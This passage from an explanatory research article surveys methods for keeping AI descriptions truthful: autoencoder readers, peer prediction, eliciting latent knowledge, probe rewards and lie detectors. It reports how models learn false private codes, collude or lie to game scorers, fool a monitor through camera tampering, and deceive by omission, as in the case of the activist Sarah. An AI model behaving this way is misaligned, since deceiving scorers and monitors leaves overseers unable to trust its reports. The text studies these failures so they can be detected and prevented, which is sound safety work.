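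Information theory explains why. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the true source X after reading description Y. With the best possible reader, the average reward is

I(X; Y) − H(X),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about the source before reading and I(X; Y) is how much the description reduces it. Swapping "red" and "blue" in every caption leaves both quantities unchanged. In this example, each policy conveys exactly one bit of information about the mug.

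A fixed reader that takes words in their ordinary sense would get every question wrong from the second policy's descriptions. The reader in CapRL doesn't train with the policy, which makes codes of this kind less likely. A policy might still learn phrases that lead one particular reader to the right answer, so it is worth testing its captions on other readers too.

Such codes do emerge, at least in simple settings. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained autoencoders on made-up stories and market scenes built from templates, so the true facts were always known. In all five runs, the standard method produced false wording that the reader relied on. In one case, the writer used a statement about a fact that hadn't yet appeared in the text, so the activation couldn't have contained it.

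Dingeto then replaced the reader with one that had never seen this writer's output. On the facts where codes had developed, the share of statements that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True statements still helped, so the new reader wasn't simply worse at reconstruction.

The larger autoencoders show less sign of private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing explanations, reordering them or translating them into French made little difference to reconstruction, and Denamganaï also found that paraphrasing did little damage. These tests can detect a code hidden in the choice or order of words, but they are less likely to detect one that uses ordinary meanings in the wrong places. If "the mug is red" is code for a blue mug, the French translation still says that the mug is red, and the reader can still take it to mean blue.

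An autoencoder can also score well without using a code, because the reader may ignore many of the specific claims in an explanation. Dingeto changed 1,517 such claims in explanations from a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and found that reconstruction depended on only about 2% of them. The method misses some claims that matter, so the true share is probably higher. But when most claims have little effect on the score, training does little to make them accurate.

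### Rewarding more than the best guess

Lek and colleagues propose changing what the reader has to do. In an ordinary autoencoder, the reader makes a single guess, and this can fail to reward useful information. Suppose an activation can point north, south, east or west, with equal probability. "East or west" rules out half the possibilities, but the average of east and west is zero, the same as the average of all four directions. When activations and guesses both have length 1, the lowest possible average error is

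2 − 2 × (length of the average activation that fits the explanation).

This is 2 with or without the explanation, so the writer gets no credit for it.

In Flow-NLA, the reader also receives a copy of the activation with random noise added, and uses the explanation to help remove the noise. If the noisy copy points roughly north-east and the explanation is "east or west", the reader can infer that the original probably points east. The writer's reward adds up how well the reader does at different noise levels, so the writer gets credit for ruling out possibilities even when the average of those remaining stays the same.

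| Model under study | Unsupported or contradicted claims, ordinary method | With Flow-NLA | Accuracy on questions about the text, ordinary method | With Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

The share of unsupported claims fell by 8 to 17 percentage points, with almost no loss of accuracy on questions about the text. Flow-NLA was better at predicting whether Gemma would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification, but worse at predicting this for the other two models.

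In the best case, more than 60% of the claims were still unsupported. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward also favours text that helps predict the activation, whether or not the original passage supports it. A code that swaps "red" and "blue" would work just as well with noise as without it.

### Making the source easier to check

Dingeto's proposal, RECAP, changes the model under study instead of the writer or reader. While that model trains, simple detectors predict chosen facts, such as whether particular words have appeared in the text, from its activations. Their errors count towards the model's training loss, so it learns to represent those facts in a way simple detectors can read. Auditors can then train a new detector and use it to check the writer's claims.

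This worked almost perfectly on the made-up stories and market scenes, where new writers stated the chosen facts correctly nearly every time and no private codes appeared. On Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text, the share of context words the writer stated correctly rose from 6% to 44%. The writer still got most of them wrong, but when the detector was given one true claim and one false one, it ranked the true claim higher about 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP.

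Dingeto also tested deliberately edited explanations. The edits replaced true words with whichever words absent from the text gave the best reconstruction score. This removed about 87% of the penalty for lying, so the score was little use for catching the false words. With RECAP, the detector still ranked true words above false ones about 95% of the time, compared with only 51% without it.

The method protects only the facts that developers choose in advance. On words outside that set, the detector did no better with RECAP than without it. The benefit also faded within a few hundred steps of further training unless the developers kept the detectors in place. Finally, the method requires changing the source itself, which is possible when the source is a language model that can be trained to make its activations easier to check, but not when it is a photograph.

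## Can models be checked against each other, or against what they know?

Even if no judge can see a photograph, developers can show it to a second model and compare the two models' descriptions. They can also examine the first model's internal activity for signs of what it recognised.

### Two witnesses to the same kitchen

*Peer prediction* scores a report by how well it predicts what another informed party will report. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed it as a way to get honest reviews of products whose quality nobody can check independently. Simply paying reviewers to agree doesn't work, because a buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated eBay seller will still expect the next buyer to be happy, and so will hide the complaint in order to agree.

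Suppose two models look at the same photographs of kitchens, one in ten of which shows a smoking pan. Each model detects the pan 80% of the time when it is there and mistakenly detects one 10% of the time when it isn't, and their mistakes are independent. Each therefore detects a pan in 17% of the photographs. When one model detects a pan, the other does so only 43% of the time, so a model rewarded for agreement does better by not reporting the pan.

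One version of the peer-prediction score is

log P(other's report, given this report) − log P(other's report).

With natural logarithms, each model scores 0.93 if both report a pan, −0.37 if only one does, and 0.06 if neither does. Agreeing on something unusual scores higher because it is less likely to happen by chance. If one model is honest, the other gets a higher average score by being honest too. A model that sees a pan averages 0.18 for reporting it and −0.13 for denying it, and a model that sees no pan averages 0.01 for saying so and −0.22 for inventing one.

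However, this depends on the other model being honest. The table gives the average score when both models follow the same strategy. In the middle column, the scorer always assumes reports are honest, while in the last column, the scorer has learned how the models really behave.

| What both models do | Scorer assumes honesty | Scorer has learned their behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Report what they see | 0.04 | 0.04 |
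| Never mention a pan | 0.06 | 0 |
| Always report a pan | 0.93 | 0 |
| Report the opposite of what they see | 0.61 | 0.04 |

When the scorer assumes honesty, always inventing a pan scores over 20 times as much as telling the truth, and even the empty answer scores slightly more than the truth. Once both models have settled on either strategy, a model that switches alone scores less. If the scorer instead learns how the models behave, repeating the same report gains them nothing, because a report that never changes can't help predict anything. But consistent lying still scores exactly as much as honesty, as with the captions that swapped "red" and "blue".

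Miller and colleagues acknowledge that raters could collude. They suggest choosing each rater's partner at random after the reports are in, and bringing in an outside expert when the ratings look suspicious. Random matching makes it harder for people to coordinate, but it won't help much if developers train copies of one model on the same score and they all drift towards the same answer. Bringing in an outside expert is a form of audit, so the expert would need access to the source.

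### A small scorer for larger models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied peer prediction to language models. Several models answer a question, and a separate scorer estimates the probability of one model's answer with and without access to another's. The scorer doesn't need to know which answer is right.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. To repair it, they collected answers from four copies of the original model, one of which they had told to deceive. A scorer with only 135 million parameters ranked the answers, and the researchers used DPO to train the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on direct ratings from either the same small scorer or a model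 with 7 billion parameters.

Three of the four copies were honest, so an answer could score well just by resembling the majority. The scorer also ranked a fixed set of answers, so the policy could not try new ways of raising its score.

Qiu and colleagues tested the first concern by changing the mix of participants. With a 7-billion-parameter scorer, deceptive answers scored higher once deceivers made up at least half of the group. A 0.36-billion-parameter scorer still gave honest answers higher scores when the group was evenly split, but results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. The researchers prove that if everyone starts with the same beliefs and the scorer is also rewarded for accurate predictions, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. A second theorem replaces the assumption of shared beliefs with that of a large and varied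 group. The scorer in the experiments was not trained to predict accurately in this way, and the researchers leave protection against collusion to future work.

They also report that peer prediction resists deception better as the participants become larger relative to the scorer. Direct ratings were worse than chance at identifying deceptive models 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times larger than the scorer. They explain this by comparing the scorer to a juror. A juror who can solve the case alone has little need of a witness, but one who can't relies heavily on testimony, so an honest witness helps a lot and a dishonest one does serious damage.

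The detailed results are less orderly. In one test, an honest and a deceptive copy of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B answered the same questions.

| Size of scorer, in billions of parameters | Questions on which the honest copy scored higher |
|---|---|
| 0.36 | 78.5% |
| 0.5 | 80.3% |
| 1.5 | 76.9% |
| 3 | 44.3% |
| 7 | 74.1% |

Small scorers did well, and the only bad result came from a mid-sized one. In a separate test, peer prediction scores had a correlation of 0.19 with correctness when the scorer had half a billion parameters, and −0.16 when it had 7 billion. Direct ratings from a 7-billion-parameter judge had a correlation of 0.24. Peer prediction therefore seems most useful when developers have no capable judge.

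It also worked much better in some subjects than in others. Across categories of questions, the correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. This is discouraging for captions and summaries, which mostly report facts instead of working through a problem.

### When witnesses make the same mistakes

Language models rarely make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1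 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Adding more models may not help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

These studies tested knowledge and forecasting, and models may disagree less predictably when they are wrong about the same clear photograph. But similar models will probably misread some of the same photographs. Suppose a shadow above a pan looks like smoke, and two models both report a smoking pan. The scorer who assumes honesty and independent mistakes gives each of them 0.93. A better model that recognises the shadow and reports no smoking pan gets −0.37 when compared with either of them.

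The better model could earn more reward by describing what might mislead the others. A caption that mentions "a shadow that looks like smoke" would help a capable scorer predict that another model will report a smoking pan. Qiu and colleagues argue more generally that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. But this only works if the caption includes the misleading detail and the scorer understands that it could mislead another model.

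The second model also needs access to the same source. If it hasn't seen the photograph and gives the usual answer that there is no smoking pan, a first model that reports a real one loses 0.37 points. If the scorer knows the second model is guessing, the first model's report earns nothing either way. Qiu and colleagues used exam-style questions, so their scorers were limited by ability. They didn't test descriptions of something only the participants could see.

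Developers can easily give a second model the same photograph or document, but giving it an agent's full log is harder, particularly if the log contains private data or reasoning that the company doesn't share. If the log is incomplete, two models that both report it accurately may still give the same false account of what happened.

### The diamond and the camera

Developers wouldn't need a second model to check the policy if they could get the policy to report everything it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem of getting such reports with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI controls complicated security equipment and predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a sequence that leads to a video they like.

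Some sequences would tamper with the camera or replace the diamond with a fake, and the video would look perfect. To predict that video correctly, the model must somehow represent the tampering. So the developers add a *reporter*, a part of the model that uses its internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

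A reporter that translates what the model knows into an answer would do just as well in this training as one that predicts what a person would believe after watching the video.

| What happens | Answer from a person watching the video | Reporter that translates the model's knowledge | Reporter that predicts the person's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief visibly takes it | No | No | No |
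| A thief takes it and the camera is fooled | Yes | No | Yes |

The training data contain only cases like the first two, because people can't give reliable answers to the third. If the labels are correct, both reporters get every training question right and receive the same score. But if people mislabel 10 of 1,000 training cases in a predictable way, the honest reporter scores lower, because it loses 10 points and the one that predicts people's beliefs loses none.

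The same could happen with a captioning model. Careful checks on clear photographs reward a policy that reports what it sees just as much as one that reports what a person checking the photograph would believe. These reports differ when the policy can make out something the person would miss.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to separate the two. In one, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then provides the labels, since the operator knows what was done. A reporter that predicted an ordinary observer's beliefs would fail this test. But a reporter that imitated a more thorough observer, who checks for every trick a person could think of, would pass and still miss a trick that no person would understand.

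The developers could also have AI assistants explain more of the world to the people providing labels, perhaps through debate. However, a model may learn things from data more easily than anyone can explain them. The labels would then reflect the best understanding people could reach with the resources available, and a reporter could learn to imitate that understanding. In the worst case, the model might not use concepts like "diamond" at all, and someone would have to work out how its concepts correspond to ours.

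These arguments are deliberately pessimistic, because Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any plausible model on which it would fail, without estimating how likely training is to produce that model. In 2021, they hoped for significant progress within a year, but no one has since found a general solution. The Alignment Research Center's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a way to distinguish predictions that the diamond will stay from predictions that it will only appear to stay.

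Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved part of the argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They define an honest answer as the one the model considers most likely to be true. Suppose the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation, and the training method has no preference among models that perform equally well. Training may then produce a model that predicts the evaluator's verdict instead of answering honestly. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every model that performs optimally will reproduce them.

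The paper's title overstates its result. The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but real training methods favour some solutions over others, and they may favour honest ones. For example, translating what the model already knows could be simpler than simulating a person. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the model divide the world into the same variables, so they leave out the problem of mismatched concepts. They suggest using the model's internal states to provide feedback in future work, because the theorem applies only to training that depends on behaviour.

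### Rewarding a model for what its internal activity shows

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and estimates the answer to one fixed question, such as whether a claim is false. It is simpler than a natural language autoencoder, which is meant to describe the activity in words. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how researchers at the company Goodfire used probes as rewards.

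The researchers asked Gemma-3-12B to write long answers about subjects such as law, history and biology. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the factual claims and checked them using web search. The researchers used Gemini's results to train one probe to locate claims in Gemma's answers and another to estimate whether each claim was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep it, retract it or correct it. Two more probes, also trained on Gemini's verdicts, scored the retractions and corrections, and these scores were the main part of the reward.

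The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. At each flagged claim, it generated 32 possible responses and used the probes to choose one. Of the 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model inventing less and 13 from the corrections and retractions. The other 35 came from inserting these while Gemma was still writing the answer, which led to fewer errors in the rest of the text.

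Much of that last effect didn't need the new training. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's shorter account of the work, reports that corrections written by the original Gemma reduced later errors by 24.9%. The 10-point figure best shows what the reward taught the policy to do without help. The policy averaged 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so the improvement didn't come from making fewer claims.

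The probes caught only 56% of the hallucinations when the system inserted corrections as it wrote, and 85% of their flags were correct. Of the errors it caught, the system corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and handled 42% badly. The same Gemini-based procedure supplied the training labels and measured the results, so its mistakes could affect both, although the researchers also checked samples by hand.

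The main advantage of probes is cost. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search to score the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, whereas their probes cost about $3,800. But the probes learned what counts as false from a judge that could look things up, so developers who want a similar reward for descriptions of private photographs would first need someone to check a sample of the descriptions. Probes let developers use a limited number of checks to guide much more training than the checks could guide directly.

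A probe can also have the same ambiguity as the two reporters. If its training labels come from a judge who misses certain errors, it may learn to detect what that judge would reject instead of what the model represents as false. A simple probe has less capacity to imitate a judge in detail, but it may still not detect what the model represents as false.

Training against a probe also risks teaching the policy to satisfy the probe without becoming more accurate. To reduce this risk, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the policy's text, so the policy could change its words but not the copy's internal workings. After training, the probes still identified good corrections, even when run on the trained policy itself. The researchers caution that heavier training might change this.

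### Lie detectors and larger models

Developers can also use a probe to decide which answers to check carefully. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Answers the probe flagged as deceptive went to an expensive labeller who could recognise lies, and the rest went to a cheap labeller who was easily fooled.

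The researchers simulated both labellers. An undetected lie got 2 points, a true answer 1 and a flagged lie −1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an undetected lie beat the truth in 73% of comparisons, but a flagged lie did so in only 12%. If the detector catches 60% of lies, a lie beats the truth in about 36% of comparisons, so lies lose on average. But a reward model that can distinguish the kinds of lie the detector misses can still reward those.

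The data consisted of 65,000 conversations in which the model had sensitive information and could either disclose it or deceive the user. The researchers set the detector to catch 99% of the lies in its data, trained a reward model on the resulting labels, and then trained the policy. Of the smallest Llama model's answers, 34% were deceptive and escaped the detector, compared with 14% of the largest's. Larger models did clearly better only when the detector caught at least 80% of lies, and the researchers trained the largest model only once. A second family of models showed a similar but noisier trend.

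Larger models did better partly because of the detector. They were also less deceptive after the initial imitation training, and the limit on drift kept them close to that starting point. At lower detection rates, however, larger models' reward models were better at favouring undetected lies, which tended to make the larger models more deceptive.

One of the answers the detector missed shows how a model can mislead by omission. An assistant was helping an activist called Sarah prepare a protest against a technology company, and had information that her personal data had leaked to the company. When asked how the preparations were going, it discussed police patrols and counter-protesters but left out the leak. The detector scored this answer only 0.0009 out of 1.

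Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried removing the expensive labeller and rejecting every flagged answer. This worked about as well, leaving roughly 10–20% undetected deception when the detector caught at least 90% of lies. But it could also discourage true answers that the detector flags by mistake. For models above 1 billion parameters, the detector wrongly flagged less than 3% of true answers when it caught 90% of lies and its training data matched the task. However, a detector trained on other models' answers flagged more than half of an 8-billion-parameter model's true answers at high detection rates.

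The study is an easier test than real training in some ways. Every comparison paired a true answer with a deceptive one, whereas two real captions may both contain errors. A lie detector may also miss a fabrication that the policy takes to be true, such as a toaster it wrongly detects in a dark corner. The study covered only deception that someone could recognise from the conversation, including the information given to the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues expect probes to have a greater advantage over text-only monitors when the relevant information is hidden, but haven't tested this.
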